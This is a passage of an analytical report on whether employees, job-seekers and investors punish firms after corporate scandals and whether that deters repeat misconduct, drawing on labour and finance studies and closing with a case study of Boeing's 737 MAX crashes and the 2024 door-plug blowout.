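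A simple comparison of firms that recover quickly with firms that recover slowly would also be misleading. Some firms recover quickly because they have reformed, others because the offence was minor or their customers had nowhere else to go. The first two groups would probably offend less afterwards and the third might offend more, so even a clear average difference would be weak evidence of the effect of speed itself. The nearest evidence is the relapse that Gallo and colleagues found after monitors left, but the pressure on those firms had come from prosecutors, not customers.

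## Do employees and job-seekers punish a disgraced employer?

Drivers who disapproved of BP could use another petrol station, but employees who disapprove of their employer have to find another job. Employees also tend to know more than customers about whether the company has changed. They can punish it by leaving or speaking out, and both they and job applicants can refuse to work there unless it pays more.

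### Leaving

Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe used LinkedIn job histories to track staff at 735 large American firms between 2013 and 2020 and see what happened after regulators penalised a firm for harming people other than its shareholders. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* reports that penalties worth 5% of annual revenue were associated with a 3.93% increase in staff turnover, and that people left at every level of seniority.

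A 3.93% increase in departures is a small response to a very large penalty. At a company with 10,000 employees that normally loses 1,500 a year, it means 59 more departures. DesJardine and Briscoe estimate that the extra departures would cost a representative firm up to $10 million, assuming that replacing someone costs a year's salary. Even if that firm's revenue were only $1 billion, a penalty of 5% of revenue would be $50 million, so the departures would add at most a fifth to it.

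Employees who left tended to join firms in the same industry with clean recent records, which DesJardine and Briscoe take as a sign of deliberate choice. But a LinkedIn profile rarely shows why someone changed employer, so some may have lost their jobs in cuts after the penalty.

According to *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026), a news report on the same research, departures rose faster when penalties came close together, spanned several states or involved a new type of violation. A firm that offends again quickly therefore loses more staff, but a firm seems to lose fewer when it repeats a familiar offence than when it commits a new one. Similarly, Moore and colleagues found that shares fall less at a second restatement than at the first.

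Staff seem to respond to accounting scandals too. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* found that turnover rose after companies corrected their accounts, and that employees held less of their employer's stock.

### Declining to apply, or asking for more

In *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market*, Gadgil and Sockin (2019) studied 11 scandals between 2013 and 2018, including the fake accounts at Wells Fargo and sexual harassment at Uber. They left out accounting fraud and product recalls, because those also reveal that a business is weaker than people thought. Their data came from Glassdoor, a website where people look for jobs, report their salaries and rate employers anonymously.

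Gadgil and Sockin measured interest in a disgraced company by taking people who had clicked on a job at a similar company, such as Lyft in Uber's case, and checking whether they also clicked on a job at the disgraced company that week. Before the scandal, 3.9% did. Four to seven weeks afterwards, the share was 0.6 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15%. The share who applied fell from 1% to about 0.7%. Clicks returned to normal after 16 weeks, and applications a few weeks later.

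The result held when the analysis included only occupations in which the disgraced company was also advertising, so a hiring freeze does not explain it. But only five companies had usable search data, and each counted equally in the average. The data contain 119 clicks on United Airlines jobs and 173 on Equifax jobs, compared with 14,491 for Facebook, so a few dozen people could have shifted the average noticeably.

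Gadgil and Sockin also found that pay rose by 1.4–2.7% at ten scandal-hit companies, relative to the same occupations elsewhere. The increase was about 12% for staff with a degree beyond a bachelor's and not significant for those without a bachelor's degree. They conclude that the companies had to pay more to attract and keep people. This is plausible, but Gadgil and Sockin could not follow individual employees, so average pay for the highly educated might also have risen because the companies hired senior lawyers and compliance specialists after a scandal.

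Staff may also demand higher pay because they fear for their jobs. Stanford's business school describes a study by Jung Ho Choi, Brandon Gipper and Sara Malik of former clients of the collapsed auditor Arthur Andersen. As these companies corrected their accounts, employees worried about layoffs and asked for higher wages. Higher pay costs a company money whatever the motive, but if staff are asking because they fear layoffs, the company could end those demands by reassuring them about their jobs, without reforming.

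An experiment can separate moral objections from worries about job security. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) paid 240 people in Zurich to take part in small labour markets. In some markets, the job was to give a client dishonest advice, which was likely to cost both the client and a UNICEF malaria fund money. In the others, the job was the same except that the advice was honest. Over 15 rounds, participants stated the lowest wage they would accept, up to 50 francs.

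Schneider and colleagues first used a separate game to test who would lie for money. In the experiment that followed, the honest job paid about 2.90 francs, and the dishonest one paid about 2.60 francs more on average. In a typical round, 91% of those who had lied requested a wage for the dishonest job, compared with 62% of those who had not. About a fifth of those who had not lied never requested a wage for it.

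Wages outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. In Swiss data from 2010 to 2016, industries that people rated as more immoral, such as tobacco and weapons, paid more. Wages were 7–15% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality, after controlling for experience, managerial duties and other factors. The industries may still differ in other ways that affect pay.

These figures probably overstate what a disgraced employer has to pay for most jobs. The laboratory job required people to do the harm themselves, but a payroll clerk at a company caught fixing prices need not take part in that. The Swiss ratings cover whole industries, whose images last much longer than the 16 weeks for which job-seekers avoided the companies in Gadgil and Sockin's study.

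### Speaking out

Employees also punish a company by criticizing it to others. In the three months after a scandal, Glassdoor ratings in Gadgil and Sockin's sample fell by 0.145 stars out of five, mainly because staff thought less of the company's culture. The share who would recommend the company to a friend dropped from about 56% to 46% after seven months. The number of reviews rose by 13–16%, so part of the fall may come from angry people who would not otherwise have posted.

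*Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that average Glassdoor ratings of companies that committed financial misconduct fell by 0.32 standard deviations in the years after the public announcement. The study used ratings from 2008 to 2016. The researchers also reason that employees see things outsiders cannot, so their opinions may help to predict misconduct. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* describes a study of 1.1 million employee ratings in which researchers likewise treat low marks for culture as a warning of false accounts. Low ratings could be a warning even if few reviewers knew about the fraud, because managers who falsify accounts may also be unpleasant to work for.

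It is less clear that reviews change conduct. In the Gabelli School of Business' *Svenja Dube, PhD, Assistant Professor of Accounting and Taxation*, Dube says her research on Glassdoor shows that the market can discipline managers, and that staff pressure can improve corporate culture without regulation. Reviewers have a direct interest in culture because they work in it. They have less reason to write about harm to customers or neighbours, and many never see it.

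### Who bears the cost

In the studies of clicks and pay, the disgraced company loses, but accounting fraud can also hurt its workers. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* (Choi and Gipper, 2019) used US Census records to follow 414,000 people who had worked at firms in the years leading up to about 200 frauds between 1991 and 2008. Compared with workers at similar firms, they earned about 9% less on average during and after the fraud, wherever they were working by then, and their rate of leaving was 12% higher.

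Many employees who left these companies did not choose to go. During a fraud, companies tended to shed existing staff and hire a larger number of cheaper recruits, apparently to look as if they were growing. When the fraud came out, they cut jobs. A revised abstract of *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* attributes most of the lost wages to these layoffs. Low earners lost more than the top 10% of earners, although they were the least likely to have taken part in the fraud. Losses were also larger where few local employers needed the same skills.

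The abstract puts the loss at "about 50% of cumulative annual wages". Walsh (2021), in *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud*, takes this to mean half of what the workers would have earned over the following decade. It more likely means half of one year's pay, spread over several years. A 9% annual shortfall adds up to half a year's pay in between five and six years, while losing half of a decade's earnings would take an average shortfall of 50% a year.

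Managers can lose pay over a scandal at a company they have already left. *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?* (Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim, 2017) examines managers who left years before their company's accounting scandal and had no part in it. *The Impact Scandal Has On Your Career* reports that 18% of the study's 2,000 or more executives, drawn from a headhunting firm's records, had worked for a scandal-hit company. Their new employers paid them about 4% less than their peers, or roughly $12,000 a year. Choi and Gipper give the range across the study's models as 4–6%. Serafeim and Groysberg add in their abstract that the penalty was larger for senior people, for recent scandals and for people who had worked close to the misconduct.

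Henley Business School reports that new chief executives at firms caught in financial misconduct receive significantly higher pay.

| Group | Pay compared with similar people elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New chief executives after financial misconduct | Significantly higher | Henley Business School |
| Staff with advanced degrees, after ten scandals | About 12% higher | Gadgil and Sockin |
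| Staff without a bachelor's degree, after the same scandals | No significant difference | Gadgil and Sockin |
| People who worked at a firm before its accounting fraud | About 9% lower | Choi and Gipper |
| Managers who left years before the scandal | 4–6% lower | Groysberg and colleagues |

The increases and the losses are compatible. Gadgil and Sockin studied large companies that kept hiring, and only people who still worked there. Choi and Gipper studied companies whose apparent success was partly false, and followed workers after they left. In the deterrence condition, the reputational penalty includes only costs to the firm. A laid-off worker's lost wages are not a cost to the firm, so they add to the harm a fraud does without making the next one less attractive. The loss to former managers could deter a little, if able people avoid companies they suspect, but it mostly falls on people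 who can no longer influence the company.

### Do departures improve conduct or remove the critics?

A company that loses valued staff after a scandal has a reason to reform. But if the people who leave are those who would have objected to the next offence or reported it, their departure also makes that offence easier to commit.

The size of each effect matters. In the first section's invented example, a firm that had already been exposed once refrained from an offence worth $10 million because closer monitoring gave it a 30% chance of losing $40 million. If departures removed enough potential whistleblowers to lower that chance to 24%, the expected cost would fall from $12 million to $9.6 million, less than the offence is worth. The prospect of losing more staff in a second scandal would have to add about $1.7 million to the penalty to deter the firm again.

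Several findings suggest that critics leave first. The employees who left in DesJardine and Briscoe's study moved to cleaner firms. In the Zurich experiment, scrupulous participants avoided the dishonest job, and people willing to lie filled more of the places. In a second experiment by Schneider and colleagues, refusing the job could not prevent any harm, because computer-controlled workers would take it instead. Anyone who accepted it could reduce the harm at a small cost to themselves. People with scruples still tended to refuse, which suggests that they mainly wanted no part in the work. If employees behave the same way, those with scruples will leave even when they could do more good by staying.

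In the same experiment, however, people hired for the harmful job paid to reduce its harm more often than people hired for a beneficial job paid to increase its benefit. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite and can't fully explain the result. The higher wage may have made the payment easier to afford. So people who accept work at a disgraced company may care more about the harm than their willingness to work there suggests.

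*Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets* tracked people who had worked under managers involved in misconduct, and found that these workers tended to move to organisations with their own history of managerial misconduct. Experiments with job-seekers and employers suggested that this was because such organisations were more tolerant of applicants associated with misconduct, not because the workers were drawn to it. The leavers DesJardine and Briscoe studied went to cleaner firms, perhaps because most of them had no personal link to an offender. A scandal could therefore concentrate the people closest to it in the companies least likely to object to further misconduct.

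None of these studies counted a company's offences after its staff left, so the effect of departures on conduct can only be inferred. Simply comparing companies that lost more staff with those that lost fewer would not settle the question, because companies that keep offending will also keep losing staff. Researchers would need departures unrelated to the company's behaviour, such as those caused by a rival opening an office nearby, to check whether companies that lost more of their experienced staff had more violations later.

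### Where employees have most power

Refusing to work for a company hurts it only if it can't easily hire someone else. In the model Schneider and colleagues use, the wage depends on what the last person the company needs to hire will accept. A company that can fill its vacancies with people who don't mind its record therefore pays no wage premium, however many others refuse to work there.

Job-seekers with scarce skills are more likely to avoid a disgraced employer. Among those with advanced degrees, clicks on disgraced companies fell by about 27% four to seven weeks after a scandal, nearly twice the fall among all job-seekers. Pay also rose most for this group. Such people can usually find another job, while the low-paid workers in Choi and Gipper's study often could not, particularly in places with few employers in their industry. Unions may give workers who can't easily leave some power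 over their employer, which would help explain why OSHA's press releases improved safety only where unions were strong.

A company has more to lose from a scandal if its staff joined for its mission. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) found in *The sustainability wage gap* that more sustainable firms pay lower wages, which suggests that people accept less money to work for an employer they approve of. Suppose a company with a payroll of $500 million pays 5% less than its rivals for this reason. If a scandal ended that advantage, the company would have to spend about $26 million more every year, far above the one-off $10 million that DesJardine and Briscoe estimate for replacing employees who leave. The AI researchers who have resigned or written open letters come from a similar workforce. But employees who believe in a company's mission may also stay if they think the work matters more than the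 scandal.

Companies may also be able to retain such staff cheaply. Columbia Business School reports an experiment at a bank in Peru, in which new employees who spent one day on a social-impact activity were 50% less likely to have left a year later than colleagues who did not. The bank was not recovering from a scandal, and its recruits had been there less than three months, so experienced staff who had witnessed an offence might be harder to retain.

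## Do investors change conduct more by selling or by staying?

Investors who object to a company's conduct can sell their shares (exit) or keep them and use their votes and access to managers to press for change (engagement). The evidence for engagement is better than the evidence for exit, though little of it concerns companies that have just been through a scandal.

### How selling could hurt a company

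When shareholders sell, the company loses no money, because the shares and cash change hands between investors. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways a sale could still matter. The buyer might press the company harder than the seller did, but this is unlikely if the seller left out of concern for the company's conduct. Or the share price might have to fall to attract a buyer, so the company would get less money for each new share it issued. Its cost of capital, the return a project must earn to be worth funding, would then rise, and it would grow more slowly.

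How much the cost of capital rises depends on how willingly other investors take the shares. In slides on the same work, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) estimate it with a formula:

rise in cost of capital ≈ M × D × [w / (1 − w)] × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, historically about 6%. D is the fraction of the stock market that socially minded investors refuse to hold, and w is the fraction of wealth those investors own. ρ is the correlation between the returns on the shunned shares and on the rest of the market. If the two groups of shares always rose and fell together, ρ would be 1 and selling would have no effect, because other investors could swap one group for the other without taking on more risk.

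The first three rows of the table are their estimates. The last row applies the formula to an invented company that makes up a thousandth of the market.

| Case | w | D | ρ | Rise, in hundredths of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Highest estimate of socially minded wealth | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| Narrower list of shunned shares | 2% | 18% | 0.8 | 0.79 |
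| One exposed company | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The last row assumes that the company's shares swing twice as much as the market, which quadruples the result in the full formula. On the main estimate, a company raising $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year, an amount its board would hardly notice. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially minded investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also checked how share prices responded when a widely used social index added or dropped a company. Prices rose by 0.24% when companies joined the index, which could easily be chance.

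Investors do charge a company more for capital after misconduct when they fear losing money. Wang and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.4 percentage points after fines and warnings in China, about 90 times the main estimate in the table. Those investors doubted the companies' accounts, whereas the sellers in Berk and van Binsbergen's model disapprove of a company that everyone else still considers a sound investment.

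Luo and Balvers (2014), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, find a larger effect. They attribute the unusually high returns on "sin stocks" to a premium for holding shares that other investors boycott, and consider its financial impact substantial. But the premium also affects firms that are not boycotted. If a company's financing costs depend partly on how closely its shares move with those of boycotted firms, it may still pay more for financing after it reforms.

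### The boycott of South Africa

The most famous divestment campaign targeted companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. About 150 educational institutions had sold their shares by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found little discernible effect on the share prices of banks and corporations with South African operations, or on South Africa's own markets. Part of their study measured the market's reaction to ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

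One explanation they offer is that the shares mostly passed to more indifferent investors, as Berk and van Binsbergen's argument would predict. They also stress that the companies did very little business in South Africa. Even a powerful boycott could not have moved share prices much if it threatened only a small part of each company's profits, so the result is weak evidence about campaigns against a company's main business.

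Share prices may also not reflect the full effect of divestment. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, a study of what divestment costs investors, acknowledges that campaigns stigmatise their targets and that social pressure can work as well as financial pressure. Share prices should have fallen if the stigma had driven away many customers, but they need not have changed if it only embarrassed directors or influenced legislators.

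### Selling with an offer to return

Investors who sell permanently give the company no reason to improve. A fund that excludes the whole oil industry, for example, will avoid an oil company even if it invests in renewable energy. In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022) compare this policy with one in which the investor holds a harmful company's shares if it has taken corrective action. The second policy, which they call tilting in some versions of the paper, rewards reform, but buying the shares also helps a harmful company to expand.

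After a scandal, the equivalent of tilting would be to sell the shares and offer to buy them back once the company had fixed the cause. In the model, managers may not believe the offer, because an investor who cares a great deal about the harm will refuse to return even after good signs of reform. Managers who foresee this will not reform, so the policy works only when the investor's concern is moderate. Edmans and colleagues also find that a partly profit-minded investor is more likely to tilt than one who cares only about reducing harm.

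If a company's corrective action isn't public, an investor might not tilt even if she can find out about it privately. But publicity also makes the share price reflect more of what the reform cost, which discourages managers who care about that price from reforming.

Even if a company believes investors will return once it reforms, its owners gain financially only if the reform costs less than the resulting rise in the company's market value. If returning investors raised the share price by 0.24%, as joining the social index did, the owners of a $10 billion company would gain $24 million. That might cover the cost of better alarms but not of giving up a profitable product.

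### Costlier capital and worse conduct

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) find in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavy polluters do more environmental damage when their financing becomes more expensive. Firms that are already clean hardly change their impact when their financing becomes cheaper. If investors moved enough money from heavy polluters to clean firms to change both groups' cost of capital noticeably, pollution could therefore increase.

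One plausible reason is that a company must pay for new equipment before it reduces pollution, so a company short of cash will keep running the old plant. The same reasoning could apply to safety training or compliance staff after a scandal, though Hartzmark and Shue studied only environmental impact. They also measured the response to financing costs in general, and a company that expected cheaper capital as soon as it reformed might behave differently.

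They add that investors often reward the wrong improvements by focusing on percentage cuts in emissions. A software company that halves its emissions from 10 tonnes to 5 looks far better than a steelmaker that cuts 2% of its 100,000 tonnes, although the steelmaker's cut is 400 times as large.

### When votes beat selling

A shareholder who stays can vote, which lets her act on a mild concern at little cost to herself. Suppose a clean-up would cost a company $20 million and spare its neighbours $100 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would bear $20 of the cost, so if her vote decided the matter, she would need to care about the neighbours only slightly to vote for the clean-up. Selling her shares instead would help the neighbours only if the sale changed the company's plans.

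In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) show in a theoretical model that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. Selling does this only if every investor is significantly socially responsible. If most investors care only about money, selling works better than voting, though neither usually achieves the best outcome.

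American voting results suggest that either this majority doesn't exist on social questions or the fund managers who vote on savers' behalf don't represent it. Among American companies in the Russell 3000 index, only proposals on governance, such as shareholder rights and board elections, won majorities in the first half of 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026). Most American shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority vote.

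### Private talks

Most engagement takes place in private, so researchers can study it only if an investor opens its files. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the records of one large institution, which cover 2,152 engagements with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009 (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015). The institution wrote letters, telephoned, met managers and voted. *Active Ownership* (2018), a trade supplement on the research, reports a success rate of 18%. Success took two or three engagements on average, and usually about a year and a half.

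Dimson and colleagues found that companies were more likely to agree to investors' requests if they were concerned about their reputations and had the capacity to change. Investors were also more likely to succeed with a company if they had succeeded with it before, and they did better on environmental and social questions when they worked together. A reputational sanction may therefore help an engaged investor, because managers who fear bad publicity have more reason to listen.

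In the year after an investor began engaging with a company, its share price rose by an average of 2.3% more than those of companies of similar size, and by 7.1% more when the engagement succeeded. If 18% of engagements succeeded, they account for only 1.3 points of the 2.3% average, so the failures must have gained about 1.2% on average. Dimson and colleagues report the return on failures as zero, presumably because chance could explain such a small gain. The investor may also have succeeded most often at companies that were already improving, so the returns don't prove that engagement caused the gains.

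### After an incident

*Does Money Talk?* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, 2022), the study closest to the question of repeat misconduct, follows companies after environmental and social incidents. Investors sold some shares afterwards, but not many. Among companies that paid managers partly in shares, those with one standard deviation more socially conscious institutional ownership cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 36.5% more and improved their environmental and social ratings by 7.2% more. Having customers in socially conscious countries was not linked to any improvement.

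Gantchev and colleagues think managers changed their conduct because they feared further sales would lower the share price, on which their wealth depended. This is hard to reconcile with Berk and van Binsbergen's tiny estimates of divestment's effect, unless managers overestimate the risk or a sudden sale hurts one company's shares more than a long-standing boycott does. The same investors may also have been talking to managers privately, in which case engagement explains some of the change.

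Another reason for caution about the emissions figure is that a company's emissions also fall when it sells a polluting plant, as in Duchin and colleagues' study.

Social funds, which advertise that they choose companies for their conduct, have a weaker record of changing that conduct. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* that these funds hold companies with less pollution, more satisfied employees and safer workplaces. But the funds' ownership did not improve the companies' conduct, even when an outside event sent the funds new money. The funds seldom used shareholder proposals, although 81% claim to engage with companies.

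The two findings can both be true. Gantchev and colleagues studied companies after something had gone wrong, when managers had a specific problem to fix. A fund that buys only well-behaved companies will own few of these.

### A shrinking ballot

Engagement in the United States partly depends on Rule 14a-8, which lets qualifying shareholders put proposals on the ballot a company sends to all its shareholders. In early 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission made it easier for companies to leave proposals out, and that November its staff largely stopped ruling on companies' requests to do so. The staff stopped answering these requests altogether in August 2026, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

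Shareholders filed fewer proposals in the 2026 season, but estimates of the drop vary widely. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) and Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) both cover meetings through June. Two news reports use figures from the voting-services company Broadridge: EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026) and Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026).

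| Measure | Change from 2025 to 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals filed | −20% | The Conference Board |
| Proposals filed, highest estimate | −47% | Glass Lewis |
| Companies' notices that they would exclude a proposal | −48.5% | Glass Lewis |
| Proposals that went to a vote | −12.4% | Glass Lewis |
| Environmental and social proposals that went to a vote | −47% | EconoTimes |
| Average support | 23% to 24% | The Conference Board |
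| Average support | Rose to 27.9% | Randall |

A 47% fall in filings is hard to reconcile with a 12.4% fall in votes unless shareholders also withdrew far fewer proposals, so the lower estimate is easier to believe. Support rose slightly, but shareholders filed fewer of the environmental and social proposals that usually lose and more of the governance proposals that tend to do better, so the rise doesn't show that investors care more about conduct. About 70% of the governance proposals came from a single proponent.

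On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the federal shareholder proposal rule. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), it argues that the rule exceeds its legal powers and has held back state law. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that shareholders would generally have to prepare and send out their own voting materials, unless state law or a company's own rules gave them a place on the ballot. The SEC invited comments until 20 November. On 18 November, BCLP's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) called approval likely but expected strong opposition and possible lawsuits.

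The Commission also objects that the rule gives proponents more leverage in negotiations. That leverage is a large part of the rule's value to engaged investors, who can offer to withdraw a proposal in return for a change. Without the rule, a big asset manager could still threaten to vote against directors, but a small shareholder would lose most of its bargaining power.

### Selling, staying and the second offence

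None of these studies counted companies' later offences. Most measured share prices, ratings or emissions, and a company can cut its emissions and still falsify its accounts. The closest evidence comes from Heath and colleagues, who found that companies' workplace safety did not improve when social funds owned shares in them. The argument that engagement reduces repeat misconduct therefore depends mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

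The case for staying is strongest when managers have cheated the shareholders, who then have both a motive and the votes to prevent a repeat. Hermitage's press campaign in Russia is a good example. When a company profits by harming outsiders, its shareholders share the profit until someone finds out. They will press for change only if they care about the victims or expect another exposure to cost them more than the offence earns.

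An investor who stays can ask the company to change what caused the offence, such as the sales targets at Wells Fargo. An investor who sells loses that right and, on Berk and van Binsbergen's figures, adds almost nothing to the expected cost of a second offence. But engagement is slow, and if success takes a year and a half and four in five attempts fail, a company has plenty of time to offend again.

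Selling and staying both work best as pressure on listed companies whose shares carry votes. An unlisted company has no public share price for sellers to push down and no vote open to outside investors. Where a founder holds shares with extra votes, a proposal from other shareholders can fail even if it wins most of the ordinary votes. Investors in an unlisted company can attach conditions when it needs new money, but Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves much, because other investors will usually fund it instead.

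## What did two rounds of scandal change at Boeing?

The American aircraft maker Boeing has had two safety scandals since 2018. Two crashes of its 737 MAX led to a criminal charge, a new chief executive and a settlement of more than $2.5 billion. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build. One company's history can't prove a general rule, but it allows a comparison of two kinds of pressure on the same factories.

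### What Boeing kept from the regulator

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s. They save fuel but push the nose up in a sharp, high-speed turn. Passenger flights don't make such turns, but aircraft have to pass tests that include them. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted facts that show how it misled the FAA about this software. MCAS could originally switch on only at high speed, between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing then extended the range down to 0.2, which covers take-off and landing.

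Boeing told the FAA staff who judge whether an aircraft is airworthy about the change, but not the separate group that decides how much extra training pilots need. It wanted that group to require no more than a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because simulator sessions would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines. In November 2016 the chief technical pilot noticed the change in a simulator and told a colleague he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but neither of them corrected the FAA.

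A Lion Air MAX crashed in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in 2019, killing 346 people in total. According to Fortune (2024), the Lion Air pilots did not know about the software, and the Ethiopian pilots knew about it but could not regain control.

The deception seems to have been a bad gamble for the company. Suppose Boeing gained $243.6 million from it, the amount of the fine it later paid. The settlement alone cost about ten times that, so lying would have been profitable on average only if the chance of exposure was below one in ten. The employees seem to have worried about a narrower risk. In 2014 the same pilot had written that he would be blamed for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars if the FAA demanded more training. A threat to the company's reputation does little to deter an employee who is more worried about missing a target.

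### The grounding and the 2021 settlement

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020 (NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*). By then Boeing had made the software less powerful, and the board had dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg.

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. The department's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021) put the total cost to the company at over $2.5 billion. About 70% of this was compensation for Boeing's airline customers, and 20% went to the victims' families.

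Boeing blamed two low-level employees. According to PubKGroup, prosecutors also traced the concealment to particular individuals and did not require an independent monitor because they decided the misconduct was not pervasive. That decision looks mistaken in hindsight, and some of the evidence against it was available at the time. The statement of facts attached to the 2021 agreement described a company-wide aim of keeping pilot training cheap, which replacing two pilots would not have changed.

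### Reforms that workers did not recognise

Boeing made many visible reforms between 2019 and 2022. The board created an aerospace safety committee and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the business units, and staff got an internal reporting channel called Speak Up. Boeing also appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives who compromised safety.

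Congress ordered an outside review in a 2020 law, and a panel of experts began work in March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews at six of the company's sites. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024 with 27 findings. The main finding was a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else at the company on safety culture.

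Managers promoted Speak Up as a preferred way to raise concerns, but staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager. The panel could not establish whether anyone systematically recorded and resolved those informal reports. A manager who set an employee's pay could also end up investigating that employee's complaint. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but did not measure what they had learned. The panel also asked Boeing for figures on whether the company's measures to protect independent safety decisions were working, and Boeing produced none.

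Boeing's executive pay changed only slightly. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. In August 2023, the company changed the wording of its safety policy from a promise to make safety "our top priority" to "safety is our foundation".

The reforms had some practical effect. Boeing employs more than 1,000 people who check and approve work on the FAA's behalf, and the panel found that moving them into a separate organisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But some of these engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones.

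The panel's evidence is limited because it comes mostly from interviews and from surveys run by unions, which often have their own disputes with management. The panel also had no comparable survey from before the crashes, so it could not tell whether the culture had improved from a worse starting point. The factory records that investigators examined after January 2024 don't rely on interviews or union surveys.

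### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 took off from Portland, Oregon, its left door plug tore away at 14,830 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an emergency exit the airline does not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets and closed it the next day. Nobody created the record that Boeing requires whenever workers remove a part, so no inspector checked that the bolts were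 back.

The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that workers had been failing to follow the instruction on removing parts for at least ten years before the accident. The problem therefore predated both crashes and persisted despite everything Boeing did in response to them. The instruction was long and unclear, and training on it was poor. Boeing had tried several times to correct the problem, and the FAA had accepted each attempt, but none worked. The NTSB also blamed the FAA, whose record systems could not identify recurring faults.

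After the blowout, the FAA spent six weeks auditing production of the 737 MAX. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). The problems went beyond paperwork to how workers handled tools and the order in which they did their jobs. Boeing's fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, failed seven of 13 checks, though FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* puts the number at six. The FAA described the audit as more thorough than its standard inspections, so Boeing's 37% failure rate can't be compared with results from earlier years. Boeing responded by promising to ensure that employees who had broken the rules understood their instructions (Fortune, 2024), which again treated the problem as one of individual workers.

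### Was the blowout a second offence?

The three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended two days after the blowout. If Boeing had kept to its terms, prosecutors would have dropped the charge six months later. Instead, the Justice Department (2024) told the court in a letter on 14 May that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The letter did not mention the door plug (MPR News, *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution*, 2024).

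The department later explained how hiding a software change from the FAA was connected to losing track of four bolts. Before Boeing delivers an aircraft, one of its employees certifies to the FAA that it is airworthy, relying on records in which mechanics "stamp" each job as complete. If the stamps are false or a removal record is missing, Boeing may again be telling the FAA something untrue. During the three years, staff submitted hundreds of reports of improper stamping. In April 2024 Boeing disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina, where the workers involved had not understood the rules.

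Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 had also warned that doing jobs out of order could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. According to the department, senior executives prioritized keeping aircraft moving through the factory over reducing out-of-order work.

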